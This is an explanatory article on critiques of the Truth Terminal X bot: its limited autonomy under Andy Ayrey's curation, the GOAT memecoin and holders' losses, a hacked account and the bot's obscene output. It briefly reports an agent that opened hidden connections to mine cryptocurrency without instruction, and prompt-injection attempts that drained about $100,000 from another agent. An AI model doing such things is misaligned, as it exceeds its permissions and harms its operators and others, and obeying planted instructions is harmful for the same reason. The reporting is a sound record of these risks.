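# Criticisms of Andy Ayrey's Truth Terminal: autonomy, obscenity, memecoin losses and safety

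## What Truth Terminal is and why it drew criticism

Truth Terminal is a language-model bot that posts on X (formerly Twitter) as @truth_terminal. Andy Ayrey, a designer and artist from New Zealand, built it and launched it in June 2024. The account, also called Terminal of Truths, became known for obscene jokes, for preaching a mock religion about an old internet shock image, and for endorsing a cryptocurrency, Goatseus Maximus (GOAT). The coin's market value passed $1 billion later that year. Admirers saw Truth Terminal as the first AI to make itself rich. Critics disputed most of that description, and some objected to the project itself.

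Ayrey came to the project from design. Ettinger, in *Is an AI that developed its own meme-based religion about to become ...*, found mostly web design and the automation of business operations among the past work on his website. He also founded a digital consultancy, Constellate, and calls himself a "trafficker of existential hope", according to Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel*, a timeline from a crypto news outlet. He had no background in coin trading. When traders took up the bot he said he was "not a crypto person at all", a remark that appears in Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?*

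### Models, prompts and memecoins

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which words come next. Before any further training, it is called a "base model" and is poor at conversation. The technology newsletter Pirate Wires gives the example of someone who asks a base model for help with homework and gets back "I have to get it done tonight", which is a plausible continuation of the text but doesn't help. Companies therefore train their models further, under human supervision, until they reply like a polite assistant. ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are both products of this kind.

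People can change a model's behaviour by prompting or fine-tuning it. A prompt is the text that opens a conversation, and it shapes what the model writes there without changing the model itself. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts. This alters its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, so the effect carries into every later conversation. In *14 items tagged “fine-tuning”*, Willison quotes a comparison of prompted text to the notes a student brings to an open-notes exam. He also points to a case of fine-tuning much like Ayrey's, in which Izzy Miller trained a model on 500,000 messages from a group chat with college friends until it could simulate the friends talking.

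A memecoin is a cryptocurrency based on a joke or trend. It usually has no function beyond the joke, so its price depends almost entirely on attention. Traders measure a coin's size by its market capitalisation, which is the latest price times the number of coins. This figure can be far larger than the amount people have paid for the coin. If someone issues a million coins and sells one for $2, the market capitalisation is $2 million, although only $2 has changed hands. The large sums in stories about GOAT are market capitalisations, and holders could not have got that much by selling.

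### From the Infinite Backrooms to X

Ayrey began in early 2024 by talking to Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's new model, through the company's developer interface. He told Pirate Wires that he steered the conversations towards sex, consciousness and disappearing into the void, subjects on which the model had few scripted answers, and that the replies grew steadily stranger. To free up his evenings, he connected two copies of Claude and let them talk to each other. He gave one copy a prompt full of ideas about self-awareness and the other a prompt, then circulating among hobbyists, that made it simulate a computer. On 19 March 2024 he opened a website, the Infinite Backrooms, to publish the results.

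The site accumulated about 9,000 conversations. Ayrey estimates that in roughly a third of them, the two models ended up discussing concepts from Hinduism, Taoism and Buddhism. Fans of the site took such passages as evidence of an emerging consciousness, according to Know Your Meme, an encyclopedia of internet culture. A simpler explanation for at least some of these passages is that the instructions encouraged both models to explore "the nature of cognition".

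Ayrey prompted Claude and did not retrain it, though some retellings wrongly say he fine-tuned it on text from 4chan, a message board known for crude humour. The mock religion therefore first appeared in the output of a commercial model that Anthropic had trained to be inoffensive, which matters when asking who or what produced the later obscenity.

That religion came out of a single conversation. Its subject was Goatse, a photograph of a man stretching open his anus, which a shock site made notorious around 2000. The two copies of Claude composed "Goatse Gospels", in which contemplating the image brings insight into the nature of existence. One line reads, "The profane is the sacred, the sacred profane". Ayrey thought it "quite a sticky meme", meaning an idea that people would pass on, and he was struck that two programs had come up with it together.

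On 20 April he published a paper about it, *When AIs Play God(se)*, with Claude as co-author and a made-up affiliation, the Department of Divine Shitposting at the University of Unbridled Speculation. (Shitposting is posting deliberately crude or pointless material.) The paper claimed that language models combine ideas so quickly and coherently that the religions they generate might "break human cognitive and cultural constraints". Ayrey expected them to reach new worldviews in a fraction of the time people needed to develop something like utilitarianism. Ettinger was unimpressed and compared the idea to the infinite monkey theorem, run at high speed. The Gospel is weak support for the larger claim because it is a twenty-year-old shock image set in borrowed mystical phrases. It was a better test of whether a joke written by machines could spread among people.

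Truth Terminal was a separate model, which Ayrey did fine-tune. He wanted it to imitate how he talks so that it could continue the conversation with Claude in his place. Anthropic does not release Claude's weights, but Meta lets developers download the weights of its Llama models and train them on new data. Ayrey used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and trained it on what he told Agnew, in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, was perhaps 500 megabytes of text.

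Accounts of what was in that text differ. Ayrey told Pirate Wires that it consisted of his own exchanges with Claude, and that a coding error had skewed the mix towards the crude and provocative ones. Blockworks lists the Backrooms conversations, the paper and "the darkest recesses of the interweb". The investor Marc Andreessen, who later gave the project money, believed that it also included philosophy and media theory, such as the works of Nick Land and Jean Baudrillard. Ayrey assembled the data, so he should know best, but his short description may well be incomplete.

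Accounts also disagree about the base model. Know Your Meme's *Truth Terminal* wrongly says the bot runs on Claude 3. Several others name Llama 3.1, which cannot be right for the first version of the bot unless Ayrey had the model before its public release. Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) is dated 23 July, and Microsoft Azure's *Meta-Llama-3.1-70B* gives the same release date for the 70-billion-parameter version, five weeks after Truth Terminal began posting. The earlier Llama 3 fits better because Meta announced it on 18 April 2024, in a range that included a 70-billion-parameter model, according to Slator's *Introducing Llama 3.1*. Ayrey may have switched to 3.1 afterwards. His interview with Agnew mentions only "Llama 70b".

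Truth Terminal's first post, on 17 June 2024, read "hello I am online and ready to dispense truths." (Pirate Wires says the account was created in July, but the date of this post rules that out.) Ayrey read the bot's drafts and approved what was posted. Goatse first appeared in the account's posts on 7 July, in a reply that mentioned "goatse_gospels", and soon the bot was writing regularly about a coming "goatse singularity".

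### Andreessen's $50,000

Andreessen is a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z, and was among the account's earliest followers. On 8 July Ayrey posted what the bot said it would do with $5 million. Andreessen shared the post with the words "FREE @truth_terminal", and a public negotiation followed. The account wrote that it and Andreessen were discussing "buying me and releasing me". Andreessen asked whether a grant would do instead. The account's reply listed a better processor, $10,000 to $15,000 for more fine-tuning, $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security", and a stipend for the bot's creator.

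He agreed, and on about 9 July he sent 0.86643115 bitcoin, then worth some $50,000, to a wallet address the account had posted. Legally and practically, Ayrey was the recipient. Andreessen later said that the grant amounted to sending Ayrey money, according to the transcript in ChainCatcher's *a16z Talks GOAT* (2024). Ettinger could not tell whether the bot had any means of using the wallet, and noted that whoever controlled it soon moved most of the bitcoin through a series of other wallets. Andreessen also said that $1,000 of the grant paid Ayrey to build an image generator for the bot.

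In the transcript from ChainCatcher, Ben Horowitz, the firm's other co-founder, says he first suspected that Ayrey was a comic genius writing the jokes himself. Andreessen says Ayrey sent him many logs of the model's conversations, which convinced him that the bot really did write that way. The logs are reasonable evidence that a model produced the text, but they came from Ayrey, and they do not show how much he shaped the public account by selecting from the model's output.

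The grant brought the bot wider attention, and it kept posting about Goatse through July and August. It also took part in conversations in the Infinite Backrooms, where one copy of Claude reprimanded it for raising the subject yet again. In a conversation shortly after the grant, Truth Terminal's stated goals included improving itself, getting more computing power, launching a token to raise $5 million, making "weird movies" and planting forests. It was therefore talking about a token well before 10 October 2024, when an anonymous user created GOAT. Truth Terminal endorsed the coin, whose market capitalisation passed $150 million within days.

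### The story that critics answered

Most people first heard of Truth Terminal through a viral post in the middle of that month by AISafetyMemes, an X account that had already written about the grant in July. The post said Andreessen had sent bitcoin to an AI agent "to help it escape into the wild", and that the agent had now "spawned" a cryptocurrency worth $150 million. An agent here is an AI system that takes its own actions to pursue a goal. The post also said the AI had discovered a meme, become obsessed with it and spread it "like a memetic supervirus", and was fast becoming a millionaire.

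Each part of this had some basis but was overstated. The grant and the coin were real, but the "escape" was a running joke between Andreessen and the account, and somebody else had made the coin. The bot's wallet did hold about $300,000 in GOAT, but a sceptic quoted by Ettinger pointed out that this was "because people send it memecoins for free". Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* went further and called the episode a "sensational fake news story". It argued that a venture capitalist had given money to a human being who could change the bot's code or shut it down whenever he liked. Protos attributed the story's success to confirmation bias, because it suited both people who feared runaway AI and people who hoped for it.

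The funder gave a second version. *Truth Terminal* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024), the 22 October page for an episode of their firm's podcast, described "an autonomous chatbot" that generates its content "independently", and said that the $50,000 had sparked its ambition to launch a token. That order of events is doubtful, because International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding*, which covered the grant as it happened, already listed a token launch among the projects the money was meant to support. The episode itself was more careful than the page. Andreessen said in it that he did not know who had created GOAT, and he and Horowitz disclaimed any connection with the coin. But they used the story to argue for combining AI with cryptocurrency, a field in which their firm invests, and an independent bot illustrated that argument better than a supervised one would have.

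Journalists never agreed on how to describe the bot's autonomy. Walker (2024), in *Billionaire Marc Andreessen Gives An Artificial Intelligence LLM $50,000*, called it "supposedly autonomous" and a few lines later simply autonomous. IBM's *AI agents evolve rapidly, challenging human oversight* called it "semi-autonomous". In October, Ayrey described Truth Terminal as "a study in memetic contagion" (the spread of ideas from mind to mind) and in the risks of letting language models generate ideas without limit or supervision.

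Critics of the project made four complaints:

- Ayrey and his admirers exaggerated the bot's autonomy, when a person stood between the model and everything it posted.
- The output was shock content, and the talk of philosophy and religion was a thin cover for it.
- The bot's endorsement drew people into buying a coin with nothing behind it but attention, and exposed them to heavy losses.
- Ayrey knew that the model was misaligned, meaning that its goals or behaviour differed from what its maker or the public would want, and he gave it a public account anyway.

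## How much the bot did on its own

Some critics thought people had exaggerated the bot's autonomy, since Ayrey stood between the model and X. He never hid this, but the descriptions he gave of his role at different times don't fully agree. Following a post from the model's input to the public account shows where he could step in.

### From the model's input to a published post

A language model produces nothing until software gives it some text to continue. Ayrey's software gave Truth Terminal text laid out like a computer terminal, where a user types commands. *A reconstruction of events*, a timeline on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the text behind one post. The input included a warning, mostly in capitals, that the model sometimes got stuck on one thread of thought and must always return to Twitter. The model then wrote the command "twitter post" and the text of a tweet. The tweet described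 a dream of being a machine learning model that was trying to learn the game Go and kept repeating the same moves, and it ended, "I am very grateful to be human."

The bot probably wrote about getting stuck because it had just processed a warning about getting stuck, although on X this looked like a glimpse of an anxious inner life. Its instructions also pushed it to keep posting, so its persistence on X is not much evidence of a drive of its own.

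Ayrey also gave the model access to its earlier conversations and posts. Lazar, a philosopher who had followed the account since its launch, writes in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent* (2024) that Ayrey gave it a limited stream of other people's posts, including some replies and direct messages, and selected which posts the bot replied to.

Ayrey's influence began before there was a finished draft to approve. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same input can lead to a different continuation each time. An operator can ask for several continuations, called branches, keep one, and have the model carry on from there. Ayrey told Agnew that he worked this way: "I select branches on this, find the salient parts and create completions". (A completion is the text that a model adds to its input.) He was looking for "branches of novelty".

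In July 2024 Ayrey said that he approved the bot's posts before publication, but that its thinking, replies, memories and conversations were solely its own, according to CoinDesk's *Crypto Degens Baited an Experimental AI Bot Into Promoting a Memecoin*. By October he described intervening less. In Lazar's summary, the bot could post anything, including sexual material, except that Ayrey filtered out racism and chose the posts it answered. Ayrey also said that he had the account's log-ins but did not post to it himself, and that he had deleted only two posts, both showing the Goatse image, as Ettinger reported.

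Someone who approves every post in advance should seldom need to delete one, so either some posts went out unread or Ayrey changed his mind about the two he deleted. The number of deletions is also only a partial measure of his filtering, because it leaves out the drafts he held back. He later mentioned to Pirate Wires "stuff that I don't let Truth Terminal tweet", which was troubling enough that he hoped to bring in a specialist in childhood trauma to work with the model.

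Branch selection is harder to reconcile with the claim that the thinking was solely the bot's. If Ayrey chose among continuations while the model was working towards a post, he influenced which ideas it pursued, as well as deciding which ones reached the public. The claim is then true only if "thinking" means the wording. The LessWrong timeline describes the bot as posting "autonomously" from 17 June, which can be true of the commands, since the model wrote them, but not of the decision to publish.

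How closely Ayrey checked the bot's posts may also have varied. When coin traders were flocking to the bot, it once posted about a token because another account had threatened to throw the bot into a bathtub with a microwave. Either Ayrey approved that post or nobody was checking closely. He eventually built a filter to reduce the bot's interactions with crypto accounts.

### What selection can do to an account

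An operator who never writes a word can still change what an account appears to be. Take a hypothetical case in which 5% of a model's drafts have some trait, such as a plan for getting money, and the operator looks at 20 drafts before choosing one. The chance that a single draft lacks the trait is 0.95, so the chance that at least one of the 20 has it is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64, or about 64%.

If the operator picks such a draft whenever one is available, the trait appears in 64% of the published posts but only 5% of the model's drafts. Readers would reasonably conclude that the bot was preoccupied with money.

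Choosing among branches has a stronger effect than choosing among finished drafts. As an invented example, suppose that a striking post requires two unusual turns in a row, each with a 5% chance. A model left alone would produce it once in 400 attempts. If drafts are independent, an operator who can choose from 20 continuations at each turn would get it about 41% of the time (0.64 × 0.64). Ayrey's statements about approval and branches do not include how many drafts he looked at for each post, so nobody can work out the real effect from them.

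This argument has a limit, which supports the bot's autonomy. Selection can only draw on what the model writes, and it isn't needed to explain a habit that the model shows constantly. Goatse was probably such a habit, since the bot brought it up often enough in the Infinite Backrooms for a copy of Claude to complain. Selection better explains the posts that made the bot look shrewd, such as a well-timed reply or a coherent plan.

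Ayrey's choices could also build on one another, because the model had access to its own earlier posts and each one he approved could become input for later ones. If he favoured a theme one month, the model would probably produce more of it the next month without further help. He said in a public Q&A that he was monitoring the bot in real time to reinforce its learning, which suggests he wanted this kind of effect.

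The grant from Andreessen raised similar suspicions. Blockworks noted that hundreds of opportunists had been pitching their own tokens to the bot, asked why it had turned to Andreessen, and guessed that Ayrey had nudged it. Blockworks had no direct evidence, and Andreessen was an early follower who joined in publicly of his own accord. Still, Ayrey could have nudged the bot just by choosing whose posts it answered, and according to Lazar, Ayrey made that choice.

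The stronger accusation, that a person was secretly writing the posts, has less evidence to support it. The price of GOAT once plunged after someone took a spelling error as proof that Truth Terminal was not an AI, but as Lazar pointed out, language models make spelling mistakes too. The plunge suggests that buyers valued GOAT partly because they believed a machine had written the posts.

### The coin and the wallet

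The viral post by AISafetyMemes presented the coin and the money as an AI's achievements. Within days, sceptics had gone through the story and found that people had carried out most of the steps. A stranger had made the coin, for under $2 according to CoinDesk, and traders had given the bot tokens, many of them hoping that it would promote theirs. Ayrey had presumably set up the bot's wallet, because the bot posted on X and had no known way to log in to a cryptocurrency site and open an account. The sceptics concluded that the episode showed little about AI compared with what it revealed about crypto traders.

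Nobody seriously disputes where the coin and the tokens came from. The argument about the wallet is weaker because it rests on what outsiders saw the bot do, not on an inspection of its software, but Ayrey's own plans support it. In mid-October 2024 he said he would add a connection that would let the bot read its wallet balance and act on it. Before then, it seems, the model could not even check the balance. Many people tried to trick the bot into sending them money by planting instructions in messages to it, a technique called prompt injection. Lazar thought this pointless because the bot "can only act through Ayrey".

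This partly settles Ettinger's doubts about who controlled the wallet. If the model had no way to move the money, a person transferred Andreessen's bitcoin to other wallets, but that does not establish who it was or whether the model had asked for the transfers.

It is also unclear how much the bot did on its own with the memecoin GOAT. On the day the coin appeared, Ayrey posted that the bot found it very funny and had "bought in". But according to Blockworks, all the GOAT in his wallet and the bot's had come as gifts. If there was a purchase, a person must have made it. Ayrey also had a part in the bot's endorsement of the coin. According to the LessWrong timeline, he asked the model directly whether it endorsed GOAT, and it answered 12 minutes later that it did. Another Blockworks newsletter called the endorsement an "apparently independent choice", a description that leaves out his question.

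Ayrey and the bot are probably best described as acting together. The model made jokes and stated wishes, and Ayrey decided which wishes to carry out. Lazar called him the bot's "proxy agent", someone who acts on its behalf after consulting it. Ayrey had chosen his role and could drop it. He said in a podcast interview that he had set out to play a gullible AI researcher whom a language model manipulates into doing its bidding.

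In January 2025 Ayrey gave the arrangement a legal form by setting up a foundation through which the bot can enter into contracts, with the help of human custodians. Pirate Wires, which reported this, also wrote that Truth Terminal had reached a certain level of success "all on its own". That claim is hard to accept because the same article describes withheld posts, a filter and custodians.

### Ayrey's account of agency

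In his interview with Agnew, Ayrey said he was unclear where the agent was, and he did not insist that the bot was autonomous. The agent might be the model, which had persuaded him to do things on its behalf by being funny; the ideas, which were catchy enough that strangers made coins out of them; or the bot as it actually ran, with Ayrey selecting the branches. He concluded that the project did not yet clearly fit the usual talk about agents.

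This reply concedes most of what the critics had said about how the bot worked. It also changes the meaning of the word. An idea that people want to repeat influences them, as a catchy song does, but the viral story was about an AI that formed a plan and got rich by carrying it out. The influence may be uncertain, but by Ayrey's own description, he made the decision to publish.

Elsewhere in the interview, Ayrey was more modest about the bot than many of his admirers were. He said that Truth Terminal "reasons like a toddler" and warned of a deep risk that people would treat language models as if they had souls. In public, though, he still performed as if the bot were a sovereign entity. Protos thought that he disclosed enough about his role "to remain truthful" while managing the bot as a character, and that seems fair. The clearest overstatements came from other people, including Andreessen's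 firm, but Ayrey's performance made them easier to believe.

### Better agents since 2024

Some people accepted the sceptics' facts but still thought the story mattered. They argued that the bot was not much of an agent, but that software could carry out all or nearly all of the same sequence once agents became capable. Lazar made a similar case in October 2024 and quoted Ayrey's description of the episode as "a shot across the bow". He also noted that machines had already done some of the work. Swarms of bots on X look for popular memes and promote coins based on them, and Truth Terminal had an exchange with another AI account, Fi, shortly before GOAT took off.

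This forecast has held up well. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes software kits that let agents manage wallets and put their own programs on a blockchain, the shared ledger that records a cryptocurrency's transactions. One ready-made agent launches memecoins and publicizes them. The paper also lists accidents. An agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to tip someone $100 in cryptocurrency but sent tokens worth $450,000. Researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba found that an agent they were developing had opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency without being told to.

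*Import AI 443* (Clark, 2026) describes Moltbook, a social network where tens of thousands of AI agents post to each other. The results have included crypto scams.

None of this is evidence of what Truth Terminal could do in 2024. Marino and Juels report that an attacker used planted instructions to make another agent, AIxbt, send away about $100,000 in cryptocurrency. People had tried much the same thing on Truth Terminal, but the model could not send anything.

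Later papers have sometimes blurred this distinction. Marino and Juels themselves present Truth Terminal as the most famous example of an agent that transacts in cryptocurrency by itself. They write that someone gave it a wallet containing GOAT and that it raised the value to over $1 million by promoting the coin. They don't mention that Ayrey approved the posts, and they don't identify any transaction that the model made. Based on the evidence from 2024, the bot does not meet their own definition.

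*Memes, Markets, and Machines* (2024), a paper about Zerebro, another AI system that generates content, cites the endorsement of GOAT as proof that AI-generated narratives can have economic effects. That claim is sound because it depends on what the model wrote, not on who published it, but it does not support the "on chain autonomy" in the paper's subtitle. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) is accurate about who created the coin, but it applies Ayrey's remark about "unsupervised infinite idea generation" to this episode. The remark fits the unattended conversations in the Infinite Backrooms much better than an account whose posts he approved.

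## What happened to people who bought GOAT

People who bought GOAT on 16 October 2024, five days after the bot endorsed it, have lost about 95% of what they paid if they still hold it. People who bought before the endorsement could have made several hundred times their money by selling at the peak. How much blame Ayrey deserves for the losses depends on his part in the endorsement, what he stood to gain, and what buyers had been led to believe.

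### From a post to a billion-dollar coin

At 10:11 pm on 10 October 2024, Truth Terminal posted about a new species called Goatseus Maximus. CoinDesk quotes its promise to keep writing about the creature "until I manifest it into existence". At 11:17 pm an X user linked the account to a new coin of that name, and others replied with the coin's address and the words "Manifestation complete". At 1:16 am Ayrey asked the model whether it endorsed the coin and would buy any. It endorsed the coin in a public post at 1:28 am, calling GOAT "a funny meme that has people excited".

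Ayrey's question probably didn't cause the bot's enthusiasm for GOAT. In a post dated 10 October, the day before the endorsement, the bot had already called Goatseus Maximus "a great meme that i am happy to see take off". GOAT holders were also constantly tagging the account. CoinDesk wrote that the bot absorbed their messages into its training data, but it more likely read them as input, since retraining a model is a separate process. Ayrey has said he chose which posts the bot answered, so the holders' tagging could hardly have worked without him.

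GOAT's market capitalisation rose more than 160-fold, from just over $1.8 million before the endorsement to $300 million by 16 October. The endorsement can't explain all of that rise, because the viral story about an AI millionaire was spreading in the same week. The bot also kept promoting itself to traders, writing in one post, "i'm going to use this power to make you all rich."

GOAT's price halved within a day around 21 October 2024 over a spelling error by the bot, according to Hoang's *GOAT Meme Coin Plummets 50% Amid Doubts Over AI-Driven 'Terminal of Truths'* (2024). Ayrey said the model's spelling got worse the longer it read X, and the price partly recovered. Later that month the coin's market capitalisation was over $800 million. CoinMarketCap's *Goatseus Maximus price* dates the peak to 17 November 2024, at $1.36 a coin. By 2026 the market capitalisation had fallen 99%, to $14.1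 million, according to CoinGecko's *Goatseus Maximus*.

### Why late buyers pay more

The anonymous creator made GOAT on pump.fun, a website where anyone can issue a coin in minutes. The site sells each new coin by a formula that raises the price with every purchase and lowers it with every sale. A coin that attracts enough money moves to an ordinary decentralised exchange, where people trade with a pool of coins and money instead of directly with each other. A common rule for such pools keeps one product constant:

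coins in the pool × dollars in the pool = constant.

In a hypothetical pool with 100 million coins and $100,000, a coin costs about $0.001. Ana spends $10,000, which brings the pool to $110,000. To keep the product of coins and dollars constant, the pool must now hold 90.9 million coins, so Ana receives 9.1 million. Ben then spends $10,000 but gets only 7.6 million coins, because Ana's purchase raised the price.

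If Ana sells first, she gets about $11,800, and Ben, who sells after her, gets about $8,200. Ignoring fees, Ana's gain of about $1,800 equals Ben's loss. GOAT pays no interest or dividends, so its traders as a group can take out only what traders have put in.

Market capitalisation can also rise by much more than buyers pay in. If a billion of the coins in the example exist, Ana and Ben's two purchases raise the market capitalisation from $1 million to $1.44 million, although they have paid in only $20,000. CoinMarketCap listed GOAT's market capitalisation as $18.9 million when the liquidity it counted, roughly what the trading pools contained, was about $1.4 million.

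### Gains and losses

Nearly a billion GOAT coins exist, so the price of one coin in dollars is close to the market capitalisation in billions of dollars. This table shows the 2026 value of $1,000 spent on GOAT at three different times, if the buyer never sold. It uses CoinGecko's price of about $0.0141 and ignores fees.

| When the buyer paid $1,000 | Price per coin | Coins bought | Value in 2026 |
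|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the endorsement | $0.0018 | about 556,000 | about $7,900 |
| 16 October 2024 | $0.30 | about 3,330 | about $47 |
| The peak, 17 November 2024 | $1.35 | about 740 | about $10 |

The earliest buyer is still in profit, and their coins would have been worth $750,000 on paper at the peak. Others who still hold GOAT are in profit only if they bought near the recent lows or in the first days after its creation, before its market capitalisation passed about $14 million.

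These are calculations, and it is much harder to document what actual people lost. Nobody appears to have published a study that tracks GOAT's wallets and adds up the gains and losses. CoinMarketCap counted about 75,900 holders, but one person can have many wallets, and an exchange can keep thousands of customers' coins in one. The count also leaves out everybody who had already sold, as well as people who bet on the price through futures contracts without owning any GOAT. According to CoinGecko's figures, trading in those contracts was 28 times the trading in the coin itself.

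ChainCatcher's *Data* (2024) describes one large trader who bought 22.48 million GOAT for $7.5 million, or about $0.33 each. On 24 October the trader sold 9.23 million of the coins, worth $7.13 million, or moved them to an exchange. The report put the profit at $9 million. The trader had roughly recovered the original stake by then, and the whole profit was in the 13.25 million coins still in the wallet. If the trader never sold those, they are now worth less than $190,000.

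At least one investor also bought GOAT because of a false story. Arthur Hayes, a well-known crypto investor, wrote that he "immediately aped in" (bought at once, without much research) when he heard that an AI had launched a memecoin and a religion. DL News, which quoted him, pointed out that the AI had not launched the coin. Hayes may well have made money because he bought early, but if a professional bought on that belief, less experienced people probably did too.

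Ownership of GOAT was fairly widely spread. Blockworks found that the ten largest holders together had only about 10% of the supply, so no single insider seemed to hold most of the coins. Large holders could still have crashed the price. In the invented pool that Ana and Ben used, selling a tenth of all the coins at once would cut the price by about three-quarters.

### What Ayrey stood to gain

Ayrey had a conflict of interest because he owned GOAT and had a say over the account that promoted it. He acknowledged this early, saying publicly by 16 October that he held some GOAT and deliberately kept the amount low so that greed would not distort his incentives.

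On 21 October Ayrey disclosed that he held 1.25 million coins, which The Defiant valued at $490,000. He wrote that other people had given him the coins and that he had passed some on to friends and AI researchers. According to IQ.wiki's *Andy Ayrey*, he said that he hoped to benefit from the token but that trading on his "insider knowledge" would go against his integrity. He added that he was disclosing his holdings to protect people who had followed the hype without understanding it.

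His holding was indeed a small share of the supply, about one-eighth of 1%, but at the peak it would have been worth about $1.7 million if he still had all the coins. He had paid nothing for them, so unlike his followers he could not lose money by holding.

The bot's wallet added to Ayrey's conflict of interest, because he managed it and the value of its holdings depended partly on which posts he let through. It contained about 1.93 million GOAT. Anyone hoping for a mention could send it more coins, and by late October it held over 300 kinds of token. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding* compared the wallet to a billboard, because traders who looked it up would see the name of every coin in it. Fans found an outline for a coin called SCOOP in the logs of the Claude conversations, created the coin, and sent the wallet half the supply, which was briefly worth more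 than $7 million.

Ayrey himself most likely bought no GOAT, though the reports conflict slightly. The Defiant says he had made zero trades. The translation in ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder* says only that he had made none since the coin "started to go crazy", so he could have bought some in the first hours. His launch-day remark about buying in was about the bot, not himself. Blockworks counted all of his and the bot's coins as gifts and put their combined holdings at about 0.3% of the supply. His 1.25 million coins and the bot's 1.93 million add up to that, but the total doesn't show how they got each coin.

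Ayrey's pledge mattered because advance knowledge of the bot's posts was worth money. On 21 October the bot briefly endorsed another coin, Russell, and its price rose 30% within hours. Anyone who had seen the draft could have bought first. Ayrey also promised to leave the bot's holdings alone until he had set up open rules for managing them. He repeated this when he moved its funds to new wallets, and CoinGape's *GOAT Price At Risk?* reported his statement that all balances would stay public and that there would be "no trades, buys, and sells" until then. Both promises were temporary and covered only trading, so he could keep them and still gain from every post that raised GOAT's price.

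### Responsibility for the endorsement

Ayrey can be criticized even if he planned nothing. He asked the question that produced the endorsement while strangers were trying to get the same answer, and he had said in July that he approved the bot's posts. If he approved this one, he chose to advertise a coin to the account's followers. If he had stopped checking by October, he had left an account with a large audience open to anyone who could get the bot to promote something. Holding the post back would have been little trouble for him.

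In Ayrey's defence, he didn't create GOAT, he said so on the day it appeared, and there is no evidence that he sold as the price rose. The coin was endorsed as a funny meme, with no promise of profit, and buyers of memecoins generally know that they are gambling. These points clear him of running a pump-and-dump, in which promoters talk up a coin to sell their own holdings. They are a weaker defence against the charge of carelessness, particularly after the post about making everyone rich.

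Ayrey himself was uneasy about the trading. He told Agnew that many people were making a lot of money from the output of "basically — a baby". Their money came from other buyers.

Ayrey's later filter against crypto accounts was sensible, but it came after Truth Terminal had endorsed GOAT. Because he approved the posts, he could have rejected the endorsement without a filter.

### The hacked account and the copycats

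The best-documented losses connected with the project came from coins other than GOAT. On 29 October 2024 someone took over Ayrey's personal X account, kept it for several days and used it to promote six scam coins. Early reports put the takings at about $602,500, which seems to cover only the first coin. In *ZachXBT's latest investigation* (2024), ZachXBT, a pseudonymous investigator who traces stolen cryptocurrency through public transaction records, put the total at $2.178 million.

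Some people suspected Ayrey of staging the hack so that he could sell worthless coins to his own followers and blame a thief, but the transfers suggest that someone else was responsible. ZachXBT found that a wallet involved in the scam sent funds to a casino deposit address that had received money from the hijacked account of a Japanese aquarium two weeks earlier. Other transfers tied it to takeovers of accounts belonging to McDonald's and the singer Usher. If Ayrey had faked the hack, he would have had no obvious reason to share a casino address with the people behind those thefts.

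ZachXBT accused a former professional *Fortnite* player from Australia and said that a second person had taken part. The allegation rests partly on matching the times of deposits and withdrawals, which is weaker evidence than a direct transfer. The argument that Ayrey was a victim does not depend on this allegation.

Qureshi's *Fortnite Player Gambles Away $3.5M From Memecoin Rug-Pulls* described the coins as rug pulls, scams in which insiders suddenly take out the money behind a coin and leave everyone else with coins they can't sell. ZachXBT attributed about $3.5 million in thefts to the whole series of hijacked accounts, so Ayrey's account brought in over 60% of the total. McDonald's is far better known, but its hijacked Instagram account brought in only about $690,000. Ayrey's account probably brought in more because his followers had just watched a coin linked to his work rise more than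 a hundredfold and were looking for the next one.

Scammers and fans made thousands of memecoins in Truth Terminal's honour, according to Pirate Wires. The most successful was Fartcoin, inspired by the bot's posts, which reached a market capitalisation of $2.4 billion in January 2025, well above GOAT's peak. Ayrey can't be blamed for every coin that strangers created, but the bot's account drew the attention that made them sellable, and the tokens sent to its wallet gave him a possible share in their success.

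### Legal protection for buyers

US investment law gives memecoin buyers little protection. In February 2025, staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of investment markets, said that typical memecoins are not securities. Under that view, nobody has to register a memecoin or publish the information that a company selling shares must provide, and buyers can't rely on federal securities law. The staff's statement is not a binding rule, and they noted that other authorities could still pursue fraud.

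A memecoin's promoter can face legal trouble. In December 2024 Haliey Welch, an internet celebrity, promoted a coin called HAWK that crashed almost immediately. Scott Armstrong, a former federal prosecutor, told Fortune (2024) that Welch would probably face lawsuits from followers and, at worst, an investigation into whether she had fraudulently induced them to buy. Ayrey's position was stronger than hers because GOAT rose for five weeks after the endorsement, a stranger had launched it, and Ayrey disclosed his holdings while the price was still climbing.

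A fraud claim would normally need a false or misleading statement that buyers relied on. The false claim that drew Hayes in, that an AI had launched the coin, did not come from Ayrey, who had denied it. Ayrey's most problematic statement is his launch-day remark that the bot had "bought in". If every coin in the bot's wallet was a gift, he wrongly told potential buyers that GOAT's most famous fan had put money into it, though he may have meant only that the bot liked the joke.

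## The obscene output and the charge of releasing a misaligned agent

Truth Terminal's obscenity came largely from a mistake in how Ayrey prepared its training data. He wanted a model that wrote as he did when he was curious and reflective, but his code included a disproportionate number of exchanges in which Claude had refused a request, such as one for Goatse memes featuring the Minions. According to Pirate Wires, these exchanges made up most of the data.

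A small error of this kind can greatly change a dataset. To use invented numbers, suppose Claude refused 50 of Ayrey's 1,000 requests and faulty code saved each refused exchange 20 times. The file would then hold 1,000 copies of refused exchanges and 950 other exchanges, so refusals would have gone from 5% of the data to 51%. The new model was meant to write Ayrey's side of the conversation, so it would have learned mostly from messages in which he was goading Claude. The resulting model reminded people of Ayrey as a teenager, when he trolled other players in *World of Warcraft*. Ayrey called it a "really funny shitpost-y misaligned thing".

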